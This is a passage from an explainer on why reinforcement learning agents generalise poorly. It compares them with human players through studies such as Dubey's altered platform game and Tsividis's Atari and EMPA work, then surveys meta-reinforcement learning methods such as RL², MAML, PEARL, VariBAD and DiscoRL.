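Part of the remedy may already sit inside common algorithms. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, considers an agent that fetches a key and then opens a door. It always arrives at the door with the key, so it can learn to try the door without checking. Some algorithms strengthen an action in proportion to Q, the return expected after taking it, and so go on strengthening a routine that already works. Many others use the advantage,

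A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where V(s) is the return expected from the state before the choice of action. Suau proves that the advantage contains the factor 1 − p, where p is how often that state and action occur among all the situations that the network treats as alike. If arriving with the key and opening the door makes up 99% of those cases, the factor is 0.01. For a case that makes up 1%, it is 0.99. Rare events, such as standing at the door without the key, then carry more weight in training.

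In three simple environments, agents trained with advantages coped when Suau moved them off their usual path, while agents trained with Q-values failed. The benefit arises because algorithms estimate each update from a limited batch of experience. With unlimited data, the two versions would make the same update on average. The benefit is also incomplete, since PPO normally uses advantages and the PPO agents in the icy maze still failed.

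### Regularisation and data augmentation

Researchers first tried remedies from image recognition, where networks also fit accidents of their training data. Regularisation discourages a network from fitting its data too closely, for example by penalising large weights or switching off random units during training. Data augmentation alters the training pictures, for instance by cropping them or changing their colours, so the network learns to ignore such differences. Cobbe and colleagues found that both raised scores on new CoinRun levels. Witty and colleagues found that smaller networks helped somewhat on Amidar, though less than taking random actions at the start.

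These methods work best against incidental details, such as the exact look of a background. They do little when a false cue is as simple and dependable as the true one. Cropping a frame of Pong shifts the ball and the opponent's paddle together, so they stay level and the paddle's position still indicates the ball's height. Recolouring CoinRun leaves the coin at the end of every level. A penalty on complexity could even favour the shortcut, since "go right" is a simpler rule than "find the coin".

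Augmentation also depends on someone knowing which differences are irrelevant. Colour doesn't matter in Pong, but in Ms. Pac-Man players need it to see which ghosts are dangerous. Neither method gives an agent the memory it would need to notice a mistake and try something else.

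## What do people bring to a new game?

The rewards in Pong give an agent no reason to follow the ball instead of the opponent's paddle, but a person seeing the game for the first time already knows what balls and paddles are for. Such expectations steer people away from many shortcuts and save them a lot of trial and error. Researchers have measured how much these expectations help by building games in which some of them no longer apply.

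### Redrawing a platform game

For *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues built a platform game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and pink enemies, picks up a key and takes it to a door. They also made altered versions with the same reward and the same shortest solution. A different group of 120 online participants played each version. The researchers told them to use the arrow keys and finish quickly, but didn't tell them the goal.

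| Version | What changed | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Meaning hidden | objects and ladders became plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Meaning reversed | hazards looked like coins and ice cream, the key and door like hazards | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Objects hidden | plain blocks as above, plus decoy blocks all along the platforms | 7.7 | 20.2 |
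| Surfaces disguised | empty space had a texture like that of platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Similarity removed | surfaces disguised, and no two platforms or ladders looked alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Ladders altered | normal-looking ladders needed alternating left and right presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Gravity turned | the whole picture rotated by 90 degrees | about 3 | more than the original |
| Controls reversed | each arrow key did the opposite of the usual | about 3 | more than the original |
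| All visual cues hidden | meaning, objects, surfaces and similarity together | 20 | 40 |

People used the pictures to work out what to do. In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door, but when both were drawn as plain blocks, only 42 of 120 players reached the key first. Misleading pictures slowed people down more than uninformative ones.

Dubey and colleagues conclude that the most important expectation is that distinct objects are worth exploring, followed by the expectation that similar things behave alike. Their figures support this ranking less firmly than they appear to, because two versions of the game remove more than one cue. The decoys added 3.4 minutes to a game that already hid the objects' meaning, and removing similarity added 2.9 minutes to one that already disguised the surfaces. Hiding meaning alone added 2.5 minutes, and disguising surfaces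 alone added 2.9. Measured by the time each change added, the four cues matter about equally.

The last row probably understates the difficulty, because many players gave up before finishing, even after the researchers more than doubled the pay. Many players said they could solve this version only by memorising it.

The disguises might also have made the screen harder for any player to read, regardless of prior knowledge. To check this, the researchers trained a reinforcement learning agent on a smaller game, in which a robot has to reach a princess. The only reward came at the end, and a standard algorithm came nowhere near solving the game in 10 million steps. They therefore used an algorithm that also rewards an agent for reaching situations it can't yet predict. Across successful runs, this agent needed an average of about 4 million actions, and hiding the meaning, the objects or the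 surfaces made no significant difference. Removing similarity nearly doubled that average. The agent's network applies the same filters to every part of the image, which amounts to a built-in assumption that things that look alike are alike.

People finished the smaller game in just under a minute, with about 3,000 key inputs. When the meaning and function of objects were hidden, they took two minutes and 6,500 inputs. The agent needed about 1,300 times as many actions as people in the first case and about 600 times as many in the second. Those cues account for roughly half of the ratio, and a very large gap remains unexplained.

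Expectations can also make people miss rewards. Another small game with a robot and a princess had extra rewards hidden in empty parts of the screen. Thirty people headed straight for the princess, and reaching her ended the game. An agent pressing buttons at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### Fifteen minutes of Atari

People learn ordinary video games quickly, not just specially designed ones. In *Human Learning in Atari*, Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017) had 127 people each spend at least 15 minutes playing one of four Atari games that was new to them. They told the players only which keys to use. Players scored better than random play within the first minute. In three of the four games, they reached the level of DeepMind's professional tester, who had practised for two hours. This comparison slightly favours the players, because the study plotted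 each person's best score so far, while the tester's figure is an average over many attempts.

The researchers compared these players with double DQN, a variant of DQN that reduces the original's tendency to overestimate returns. Within a few minutes, people passed the scores the agent reached after 46 and 115 hours of play. In Frostbite and Venture, they also passed the score it reached after 920 hours. People were already known to do better than the agent in these two games, while the agent did better in the other two.

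One experiment compared new players' average scores on their first attempt at Frostbite. Those who played the normal game without preparation scored 356. Those who played with the birds, fish, crabs and clams blurred into coloured smudges scored 417, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Players who first watched a good 90-second attempt scored 1,144, and those who first read the instruction manual scored 1,848.

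Blurring the objects in Frostbite seems to have mattered less than hiding what objects were in the platform game, which more than doubled the time players took. The platform game's key and door work as people expect, but birds in Frostbite push the player about, which real birds can't do, so knowing about birds doesn't help much. The blurring also left the ice, water and igloo recognisable, so players kept the most useful pictures. The benefit of the manual is more revealing, because players who had watched a video could have copied what they saw, while a manual only describes the game and readers have to turn that description into actions.

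*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) records people thinking aloud as they play the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, which come without instructions. Across 144 winning sessions, players correctly recognised a rule before seeing it take effect only 4% of the time. In about a quarter of the sessions, they compared something in the game to something they knew from elsewhere. One player took an object for a teleporting pipe from Mario, then dropped the idea when the game didn't support it. In half of the sessions, players gave rough descriptions, for example that an enemy follows the player, without saying how far behind. That was enough to plan a detour. The study includes only people who won, so it can't show whether those who lost reasoned differently. But it suggests that people seldom know a new game's rules in advance, and that their advantage lies more in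 making sensible guesses and noticing when they are wrong.

### The case for building models

Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) offer an influential explanation of this speed in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*. They argue that people learn a model of how the world works, with objects, causes and effects, rather than learning to recognise patterns that predict reward. Infants already expect objects to persist and to move along smooth paths, and they understand that other people have goals. As people learn more, they combine such knowledge into models of new situations.

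Lake and colleagues' main example is Frostbite. The original DQN trained on it for 924 hours and reached less than 10% of the professional tester's score. They care as much about what a player can do after learning the game. They suggest asking a competent player to get the lowest possible score, die as quickly as possible, or touch every ice floe exactly once. They expect people to manage these goals with little or no further practice.

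A model makes such switches possible because it keeps the transition rule T(s′ | s, a) separate from the reward rule. A player who knows what each action does can plan for a new reward straight away. DQN estimates the return from each action under the original reward, and those estimates are of little use when the aim is to lose. The claim about people is a conjecture by Lake and colleagues, not an experimental result.

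### An agent that infers the rules

Some of the same researchers later built an agent along these lines, called EMPA ("Exploring, Modeling, Planning Agent"). Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, and call the approach theory-based reinforcement learning. EMPA represents a game as a short program with three parts. The first describes each kind of object and how it moves. The second describes what happens when two kinds of object touch, such as one pushing, destroying or picking up the other. The third defines when the player wins or loses.

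EMPA has to find out which program describes the game in front of it. With ten kinds of object there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possibilities. It scores a candidate set of rules θ by Bayes' rule:

p(θ | what happened) ∝ p(what happened | θ) × p(θ).

The last term is the same for every θ, so EMPA starts by treating every θ as equally likely. Suppose the player's white square touches a red square for the first time and the red one disappears. This fits the rule "touching destroys red" but not the rule "red blocks white". EMPA gives a probability of 1 − ε to events that fit the rules and ε to events that don't, where ε is small. If ε were 0.01, this single touch would favour the first rule by 99 to 1. If a red square later survives a touch, EMPA adds a condition to the rule, such as that the player must be carrying a certain item.

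EMPA can learn a lot from one contact because it assumes that all objects of a kind behave alike. So it explores by planning to bring together kinds of object that it hasn't yet seen touch, rather than by pressing buttons at random. After picking something up, it tests again what happens when the player touches things, because a door that was shut may now open. It also tries to remove every object of a kind, to find out whether that wins or loses the game.

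EMPA chooses its actions by using the most probable rules to simulate the game and searching through possible sequences of moves. A win may be hundreds of moves away, so the search also gives credit for partial progress, such as collecting one of several diamonds or moving closer to the next. When the game differs from the prediction in a way that matters, EMPA plans again.

The test used 90 games of four to six levels each, and 300 people, with 20 people on each game. Every object appeared as a plain square whose colour varied from person to person, so the pictures carried no meaning. Tsividis and colleagues measured learning efficiency as

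(levels won / levels in the game) × (levels won / steps taken).

A player who wins all five levels in 1,000 steps scores 1 × 5/1,000 = 0.005. One who wins two of the five in 100,000 steps scores 0.4 × 2/100,000 = 0.000008, which is 625 times lower.

EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games, and it did better than people on about two thirds of them. Double DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less on 22. In Bait, where the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key, EMPA solved all five levels in under 1,000 steps. Double DQN took 250,000 steps to solve two and didn't solve the others within a million.

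Double DQN did worse than people partly because of its design. People generally finished a game within 1,000 actions, while the best version of double DQN reduced its random button-pressing gradually over its first 100,000. It was therefore still acting almost entirely at random when most people had finished.

EMPA also had a lot of help. The games were written in a language for describing video games, and EMPA's candidate rules came from a subset of the same language, so its programmers had largely ensured that the candidates included the correct rules. It received a list of objects and their positions instead of a picture. It was also given which object it controlled and which objects were walls, though not what walls do. It assumed that contacts always have the same effect, and it could use up to 24 hours of computing on each game. The result shows that knowledge of this kind is enough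 for learning at human speed in such games, but not how an agent could acquire that knowledge or whether the method would work in a world that the language describes less well.

Even with all this help, the way EMPA explored mattered. When the researchers replaced its planned experiments with random actions, its failure rate was about the same as double DQN's.

EMPA learned only by playing, but people also learn from each other, as when they read the Frostbite manual. In *Language and Experience* (2025), Colas, Mills and colleagues extended the approach to written advice. They used a language model to estimate how likely someone would be to write a given message if they believed a given set of rules. A warning to avoid yellow squares then counts as evidence that yellow kills the player. In experiments with 120 people and ten games, advice from earlier players helped both people and the model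 avoid fatal mistakes and make key discoveries sooner.

### Is it fair to compare an adult with an untrained network?

A person new to Frostbite has a brain shaped by evolution and years of experience seeing, moving and solving problems, whereas DQN starts with random weights. Lake and colleagues quote a reviewer who objected that the two are solving different tasks, rather than the same task in different ways. On this view, a network with comparable experience might generalise as well as a person.

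They accept the difference but argue that it supports their case. People never start from scratch, so a machine meant to learn as quickly needs a similar starting point, whether its designers build it in or the machine learns it. But they doubt that ordinary networks would acquire one just by training on more data, because adjusting weights doesn't change a network's basic structure.

This reply is convincing as advice to engineers. But if the gap between 924 hours and two reflects different starting points, it isn't evidence that people have a better learning algorithm, though it is often used that way. The gap combines the effects of prior knowledge and of the algorithm, and we can't tell from the two figures how much each contributes.

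Other comparisons hold up better. The platform game and Frostbite manual experiments compare people with people, who all bring a lifetime of experience. The versions of EMPA with and without planned exploration have the same built-in knowledge. A lifetime of experience may explain why people cope with altered Atari games, but the agents' failures on them still show poor generalisation. Those agents had played the original for weeks but scored lower when it became easier.

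Some of people's advantage in learning speed remains when the comparison starts from equal scores. In the Atari study by Tsividis and colleagues, double DQN needed 69 hours of play to get from its 46-hour score to its 115-hour score. People passed both scores within a few minutes. The agent had already had 46 hours to learn to make sense of the screen, so having to learn to see can't fully explain the gap, though people's other knowledge still could.

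### Where a head start can come from

Some of what people bring doesn't depend on language or on having played video games. Guimarães, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recreated on a screen a branching maze that other researchers had used to test mice in the dark (*Humans and Mice Navigate Mazes Alike. Can AI Beat Them?*). People could see only a step or two ahead. They collected an average of 16.4 rewards in an hour, compared with 18.6 for untrained mice. On their first trip into the maze, both people and mice returned home faster than they had found the reward, which suggests they had kept track of where home was. Some people remembered the trick of following a wall, which slowed them down.

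The researchers also tested a DQN agent and OpenAI's o1-mini, a language model from 2024. Neither collected any reward when the input described only the squares next to the agent. Many places in such a maze look identical from close up, and a policy without memory can't tell them apart. The researchers then added the agent's coordinates and direction to the input, to stand in for an animal's sense of its own movement. DQN then learned the best path after 100,000 steps, and the language model collected a few rewards in the 600 steps that fitted into its memory. DQN had therefore failed completely because it lacked information that people and mice work out for themselves as they move. It still learned slowly, although 100,000 steps took only a minute on one graphics processor.

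Language models, which are pretrained on human writing, allow a more direct test of the objection. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared eight of them with 32 people on games of the kind used to test EMPA. The people and the models were given only colours and positions, and the models learned in context, with fixed weights. The researchers measured how far each system was from people in the number of steps it needed for a first win on a level, on a logarithmic scale where 0 is a perfect match. The language models scored between 0.28 and 0.65, EMPA 0.49 and double DQN 3.07. EfficientZero V2, which learns a model of each game with a neural network, scored 3.22. Yet *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) names EfficientZero V2 as the best agent on a benchmark of fast learning, which allows less than two hours of play per Atari game.

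So a network can acquire much of the head start by training on data, without anyone writing the rules of possible games into it. This counts against Lake and colleagues' doubt. But the models still don't fully match people. The best model solved 65% of the levels it faced, while people solved 75% of theirs under a different time limit. After winning a level, people took a median of 32 steps to win it again, while the models' medians were between 45 and 88, often because a model repeated its first route, including its detours.

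The models also started with prior knowledge. Their instructions included general hints about such games, and Botos and colleagues note that they couldn't control for what the training text contained. That text includes what many people have already worked out about keys, doors and enemies. Whether reinforcement learning alone can give an agent a comparable head start is a separate question. Lake and colleagues thought that practice on many related tasks might supply part of it, but only for an agent that could already represent objects and causes.

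## How does meta-reinforcement learning teach an agent to learn?

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an agent for doing well at the task it trains on. In meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL), the agent trains on many related tasks without knowing which one it faces, and its performance while it finds out counts towards the reward. Meta-RL therefore gives the agent a form of practice on related tasks, which Lake and colleagues thought might give people part of their head start.

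### Rewarding a whole session

An agent plays a slot machine with two arms, A and B. In half of all tasks, A always pays 1 and B pays nothing, and in the other half the payouts are reversed. The agent has three pulls and doesn't know which task it is in. If it pulls A every time, it earns 3 in half of the tasks and 0 in the rest, an average of 1.5. If it tries A and switches to B when A pays nothing, it earns 3 in half of the tasks and 2 in the rest, an average of 2.5. No strategy can average more, because the first pull is a guess worth 0.5 on average and the other two can pay at most 1 each.

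Switching requires a memory of the first pull. If each pull were a separate attempt and the agent forgot everything in between, it would average 1.5 whatever it did. Meta-RL therefore scores the agent on a session, a series of attempts at the same task during which it keeps what it has learned. In a simplified version of the formula that Beck and colleagues give, training looks for the weights θ that maximise

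J(θ) = the average, over tasks M drawn from p(M), of the expected total G₁ + G₂ + … + G_H.

Here p(M) is the task distribution, which gives the probability of each training task. H is the number of attempts in a session, and G₁ is the return from the first attempt, G₂ from the second, and so on. Some versions leave the first few attempts out of the total, so that the agent can explore without lowering it. If the first pull didn't count in the example, the switching strategy would earn the full 2 points in every session.

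Learning now happens at two levels. In the inner loop, the agent learns about its current task. In the outer loop, a training algorithm adjusts θ over many sessions on different tasks so that the inner loop works better. Beck and colleagues use the example of a robot cook. In the inner loop, the robot learns where the pots are in a particular kitchen. Outer-loop training across many kitchens teaches it that opening cupboards is a good way to find them.

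Methods differ in what the outer loop learns and in what changes when the agent meets a new task.

| Approach | What the outer loop learns | What changes on a new task |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-based (RL²) | a network that uses its own history | the contents of its memory |
| Gradient-based (MAML) | a set of starting weights | the weights, by a few small steps |
| Task inference (PEARL, VariBAD) | how to estimate the task and act on the estimate | the estimate |
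| Learned update rule (DiscoRL) | a rule for turning experience into weight changes | all the weights, from a random start |

### A memory that lasts from one attempt to the next

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, used a recurrent network, which carries a set of numbers from each step to the next as a memory. Training goes as follows:

1. Draw a task from the distribution and clear the network's memory.
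2. Let the agent make several attempts at the task. At each step, give the network the new observation, its previous action, the reward that followed and a signal for whether the attempt has ended. Keep the memory when a new attempt starts.
3. After sessions on many tasks, use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to adjust the weights so that the total return of a session rises.

After training, the network's weights stay fixed, so any improvement on a new task comes from its memory. In the two-armed example, after a failed first pull, the memory records that A gave no reward, and training tends to produce weights that make the agent pull B next. The name RL² stands for fast reinforcement learning via slow reinforcement learning, because the slow algorithm in the outer loop produces a faster one inside the network.

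Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) proposed nearly the same method in the same month, in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. They also showed that the reward input is essential. When they removed only that input, their agents did no better than chance on slot-machine tasks.

Duan and colleagues tested RL² on slot machines whose arms paid out with different, randomly chosen probabilities. They compared it with several hand-designed strategies, including one based on the Gittins index, a number calculated for each arm. That strategy is the best possible for endless sessions with discounted rewards. The scores below are average total rewards over 1,000 machines.

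| Machine | Random pulls | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 5 arms, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| 50 arms, 100 pulls | 49.8 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

RL² kept up with the Gittins strategy except in the longest sessions with the most arms, where it achieved 88% of that strategy's gain over random pulls. When the researchers trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins strategy, it performed as well as the strategy itself. The network could therefore carry out a better strategy, but the outer loop had failed to find it.

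Longer sessions caused the same trouble in small random environments with ten states and five actions. Over 10 attempts, RL² earned 156.2, compared with 150.2 for the best of six hand-designed methods. Over 100 attempts, RL² earned 1,914, compared with 1,974 for the best hand-designed method. Duan and colleagues suggest that RL² did well in short sessions because it learned to stop exploring early. Ten attempts are too few to work out an environment with 140 unknown quantities, so an agent does better by settling early on a good option.

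Memory is generally hard to train. Beck and colleagues explain that the training signal in a recurrent network can shrink towards zero or grow uncontrollably as it passes back through many steps. Transformers partly avoid this problem because they can look back over the whole history directly, but they need a lot of computation in long sessions and are hard to train by reinforcement learning. They have worked at large scale, as in DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA), with the help of a carefully ordered series of training tasks. LaMer, a more recent method, applies the whole-session objective to language-model agents.

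### What a fully trained agent has learned

A Bayes-optimal agent starts with a probability for each possible task and revises those probabilities by Bayes' rule, as EMPA does with its candidate rules. It always chooses the action with the highest expected return over the rest of the session. P(M | h) is the revised probability of task M after a history h of observations, actions and rewards. In the two-armed example, the probabilities start at 0.5 each. If A gives no reward, the probability that A is the rewarding arm falls to 0 and the probability for B rises to 1, so the agent switches to B.

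Training on the whole-session objective leads to Bayes-optimal behaviour without anyone programming Bayes' rule into the agent. The network's input doesn't include which task it is in, so it must respond the same way to every task that produces the same history. Among training sessions with history h, each task M occurs in proportion P(M | h). The response with the highest average reward over the session is therefore the one a Bayes-optimal agent would choose.

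Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, compared meta-trained networks with optimal agents on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed slot machines, all simple enough to calculate the optimal strategy exactly. After training, the networks' predictions and rewards were almost indistinguishable from the optimal ones. The researchers also compared how the agents worked internally, by translating one agent's memory into the other's and checking whether it still produced the right outputs. Translating from the network to the optimal agent worked well, but the reverse was less accurate, probably because the networks stored more than they needed. For example, an optimal predictor of coin tosses needs only the number of heads and tails, while a network may also record their order.

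This equivalence holds only if the network can represent the optimal strategy and training reaches it. Mikulik and colleagues point out that either condition may fail in more complex tasks. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, for example, RL²'s training did not reach the optimal strategy.

Even when both hold, the agent is optimal only for the distribution it trained on. Suppose the slot machine also had a third arm, C, that never paid in training but is the only arm that pays in the test. The agent pulls A, switches to B, stays with B and earns 0. A learner that gave C even a small chance of paying would try it on the third pull and earn 1. But the trained agent starts with a probability of 0 for C, and multiplying 0 by any amount of evidence still gives 0. Once both A and B have failed, Bayes' rule gives no answer, because that history has probability 0 under the training distribution. The network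 will still pick an arm, but no reward in training shaped that choice.

If C gave a reward in 1% of training tasks, the optimal strategy would be to try A, then B, then C. But trying C rather than B on the third pull would add only 0.01 to the average return of about 2.5. Training could easily stop before the agent learned to try C, just as the mouse in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' maze kept running to the corner when only a few training levels had the cheese elsewhere.

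Meta-RL therefore solves part of the problem that Ghosh and colleagues identified, which is that ordinary training hides uncertainty from the agent. A meta-trained agent learns to deal with uncertainty, but only about which of its training tasks it is in. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes this limit by calling Bayes-optimal agents ambiguity-neutral, meaning that they act in an unfamiliar situation as if they knew the odds. The paper proposes changes to meta-training that make agents behave differently when they lack knowledge, and shows the effect in basic decision-making experiments.

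An agent that has practised on too few tasks can also perform well on those but poorly on new tasks from the same distribution. Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks*, call this meta-overfitting. The way the agent has learned to learn fits the training tasks too closely, much as an ordinary agent's behaviour can fit its training levels too closely.

Specialisation also makes the method fast. Wang and colleagues give the example of two arms whose chances of paying always add up to 1, so that pulling either arm gives information about both. Standard strategies treat the arms as unrelated and waste pulls, while an agent that trains on such pairs can learn to use the connection. The same habit would mislead it on machines where the connection doesn't hold. Wang and colleagues found that their agents' strategies generalised only to a certain extent beyond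 their training distribution.

### A starting point for quick weight changes

One way to depend less on the training distribution is to keep an ordinary learning algorithm in the inner loop and improve only the point from which it starts. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn and colleagues introduced in 2017, does this. Let Jᵢ(θ) be the estimated return on task i of a policy with weights θ. The agent plays the task with its starting weights θ, then takes a small step in the direction that raises the return:

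φᵢ = θ + α ∇Jᵢ(θ).

It then plays the same task again with the adjusted weights φᵢ. The outer loop changes the starting weights so that the policies do better after their adjustment:

θ ← θ + β ∇_θ Σᵢ Jᵢ(φᵢ).

The step sizes are α and β, and the sum runs over a batch of training tasks. Ordinary training on several tasks would use Jᵢ(θ) in the second equation, and so look for weights that already do well on all of them. MAML looks for weights from which one or a few steps lead to a good policy for each task, even though the starting policy may be mediocre.

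The second equation is harder to compute than it looks, because φᵢ itself depends on θ. With a single weight, the chain rule gives

dJ(φ)/dθ = J′(φ) × (1 + αJ″(θ)).

The factor in brackets measures how far the end point moves when the starting point moves. It requires a second derivative, which some versions leave out to save computing. The starting policy's actions also determine what data the first step uses. According to Beck and colleagues, implementations often ignore this effect because estimates of it are very noisy. The agent then gets no credit for early actions that were useful only because they provided information.

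Another weakness is that the simplest policy gradient learns nothing from a reward of 0. It multiplies the reward by the change in weights that would make the chosen action more likely, so the weights don't change when the reward is 0. Suppose an agent on the two-armed machine starts by choosing between A and B at random. If the first pull pays, a large enough step makes it choose the right arm from then on, and it earns 3. If the first pull fails, it keeps guessing and earns 1 on average. Its overall average is 2, compared with 2.5 for the memory-based agent. Subtracting the average reward from each result fixes the problem here, because a failure then counts as −0.5 and makes the agent more likely to choose the other arm.

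In realistic tasks, a single attempt gives a very noisy estimate of the best direction in which to change the policy, so MAML usually needs several attempts before each step. In Beck and colleagues' example of a robot cook, a memory-based robot could learn never to touch a hot stove twice, while a gradient-based one might touch it several times before its policy changed. The outer loop also uses data inefficiently, because it generally needs fresh data from the current policy.

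In return, MAML's inner loop can keep learning on a task unlike any in training. If the policy still pulls arm C now and then, the first payout will make it more likely to choose C again, and the agent will eventually settle on that arm. Three pulls are too few for that, but hundreds may be enough. A robot cook that had never seen a stove could learn to use one in the same way. Beck and colleagues add that the mathematical guarantees behind this are weak, and that a single noisy step can make a policy worse.

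Learning to learn may also account for only part of MAML's success. *From Trajectories to Instructions* (Singla, Natarajan and Diddigi, 2026) cites earlier research that traced most of that success to reusable features, meaning ways of processing the input that suit all the tasks. That finding led to ANIL, a variant whose inner loop adjusts only the network's last layer. Beck and colleagues note that when tasks or data are scarce, it can even be better to train without the inner loop and then fine-tune the network on the new task. In those cases, MAML's benefit is hard to distinguish from that of ordinary pretraining.

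Singla and colleagues replaced the inner loop with a second network that turns a written description of the task into a change to the policy's weights, so the agent doesn't have to play the task first. In seven families of grid-world tasks, MAML took between 1.4 and 2.5 times as long per training iteration as their method. Their method needs a description of the task in advance, whereas MAML can work from rewards alone.

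### An explicit estimate of the task

A memory-based agent has to learn from the return both what to remember and how to act on it. Task-inference methods train what to remember separately, using a network that estimates which task the agent is in. The policy takes that estimate as an additional input. If the designers know what distinguishes the training tasks, such as the position of the stove in each kitchen, they can use it as a label and train the network to predict it. PEARL and VariBAD don't need these labels.

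VariBAD (variational Bayes-adaptive deep RL) uses a recurrent network to summarise the agent's experience as a mean and a variance for hidden numbers that describe the task. The network learns to produce summaries that predict the session's rewards and next states. To predict these well, a summary must contain whatever makes this task different from the others. The policy receives both the mean and the variance, so it can behave differently when the estimate is uncertain.

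PEARL (probabilistic embeddings for actor-critic RL) lets each transition, meaning one step with its action, reward and next state, contribute its own estimate of the hidden numbers. It then multiplies these estimates together:

q(z | experience) ∝ q(z | transition 1) × q(z | transition 2) × …

Here z stands for the hidden numbers and each q is a bell curve. If four transitions each give an estimate with a variance of 1, the combined estimate has a variance of 1/4. More transitions make the estimate more precise, and their order does not matter. PEARL can also train on stored experience from earlier policies, so it needs less new data.

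PEARL's policy receives one value of z drawn at random from the estimate, rather than the whole estimate, and acts as if that value were correct. On the two-armed machine this works well, because the agent guesses that A pays, tries it and finds out. It works less well when an action is useful only for the information it gives. For example, a machine might have ten arms, only one of which pays, and a button that uses up one of the agent's ten pulls, pays nothing and reveals the right arm. An agent that presses the button first earns 9, while one that tries the arms in turn earns 5.5 on average. An agent that acts on one guess at a time has no reason to press the button, because the button is useless if the guess is assumed to be correct. VariBAD's policy also receives the uncertainty in the estimate, so it can learn to press the button.

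Training the estimate separately can make learning more stable, because predicting rewards and states gives the network a useful signal even when the return doesn't. But the network may use capacity on details that don't affect what the agent should do, such as the amount of oxygen in the kitchen, an example from Beck and colleagues. The more serious failure occurs when a new task doesn't correspond to any of the hidden numbers. If the training tasks differed only in whether A or B gave a reward, the summary can't represent a reward from C, so the policy can't act on it.

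### Learning the update rule itself

All of these agents adapt quickly because they specialise in a family of tasks. Other researchers try to learn a general algorithm that can train new agents from scratch on almost any task. They aim to replace hand-designed methods such as DQN and PPO rather than to make agents adapt within a few attempts, and the learned algorithm may still need millions of steps to train an agent.

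An early example is Learned Policy Gradient. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh et al. (2020) learned it entirely on toy environments and found that it could train agents to play Atari games, although their scores were modest. Its successor, DiscoRL, appeared in *Nature* in 2025. In *disco rl*, a Google DeepMind summary of that work, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe replacing the usual equations with a neural network, the meta-network.

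In DQN, people decided what the agent should predict and how to correct the prediction after each reward. A DiscoRL agent also makes predictions whose meaning the designers did not define. The meta-network takes in the agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and produces targets for the action probabilities and the predictions. The agent then adjusts its weights to bring its outputs closer to these targets.

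The meta-network starts with random weights, so its targets are useless at first. Many agents train with it in parallel, each in its own environment. The outer loop measures how well they do and works backwards through their updates to calculate how to change the meta-network so that agents get more reward. After this training, the meta-network stays fixed and can train new agents in other environments. The predictions came to carry information about upcoming large rewards and about how undecided the agent's policy would soon be.

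The researchers discovered one version of the rule, Disco57, using the 57 standard Atari games. They then used it, unchanged, to train new agents on Procgen and on DMLab-30, a set of tasks in three-dimensional worlds. For a second version, Disco103, they added those two collections to the games used for discovery. They tested both versions on three environments that they had not used to discover either one: the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL beat or was competitive with the best existing algorithms on a number of benchmarks, and that it worked well in environments unlike those used for discovery. It also improved when they used more, and more varied, environments to discover it.

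This differs from the kind of generalisation that fails in altered Atari games. The way of learning carries over to Sokoban, but each new agent starts with random weights and no skill at the game. Nothing in these results suggests that the trained agent would cope any better than a DQN agent if someone then changed the game.

Discovering a rule also takes a lot of computation. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) cites 60 hours on 2,048 of Google's specialised processor cores for Disco103, and about 34 billion steps of play for Disco57 to reach its best rule. Gaspard also tested Disco103 with much smaller networks and only 4 million steps per agent, on two control tasks and four Atari games. It beat DQN on two of the six and did worse on the rest. In Breakout it averaged 1.55 points, barely more than the 1.42 of a rule with random weights, while DQN averaged 9.18. All four Atari games were among those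 used to discover the rule, but Gaspard's agents received the console's memory instead of the picture and had a small fraction of the usual training. The test therefore shows that the rule's advantage depends on the conditions, but it doesn't show that the original results were wrong.

*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) tests whether the learned rule Disco103 helps an agent adjust when its task changes partway through training. Luo reversed the controls in Catch, a simple game of catching a falling ball. The Disco103 agent recovered much faster than a DQN agent, but DQN had been learning from a larger store of old experience, most of which was now misleading. When Luo gave both agents stores of the same size, DQN recovered slightly faster, so Disco103's apparent advantage had come from the difference in store size rather than from the learned rule. Disco103 was also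 no better at finding rare rewards. In a test where the agent must make a long series of correct moves before it earns anything, it reached the same maximum depth as DQN and an older hand-designed algorithm.

It is still unclear what kind of environment is needed to discover a good rule. Gaspard used random neural networks to generate sixteen artificial games instead of relying on human-designed ones. The resulting rule beat its untrained starting point on all 26 games in the study, including the six that people had designed, but DQN still beat it on most of them. It is also unclear which search method to use. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers had rarely compared the ways of learning such algorithms. One of the newest methods uses language models to write and revise the rule as program code. In *Evolutionary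 Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026), the candidate programs could change only how the agent learns. The size of its policy network and the optimiser stayed the same, so any difference in score had to come from the rule.

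## How do more varied training environments improve transfer?

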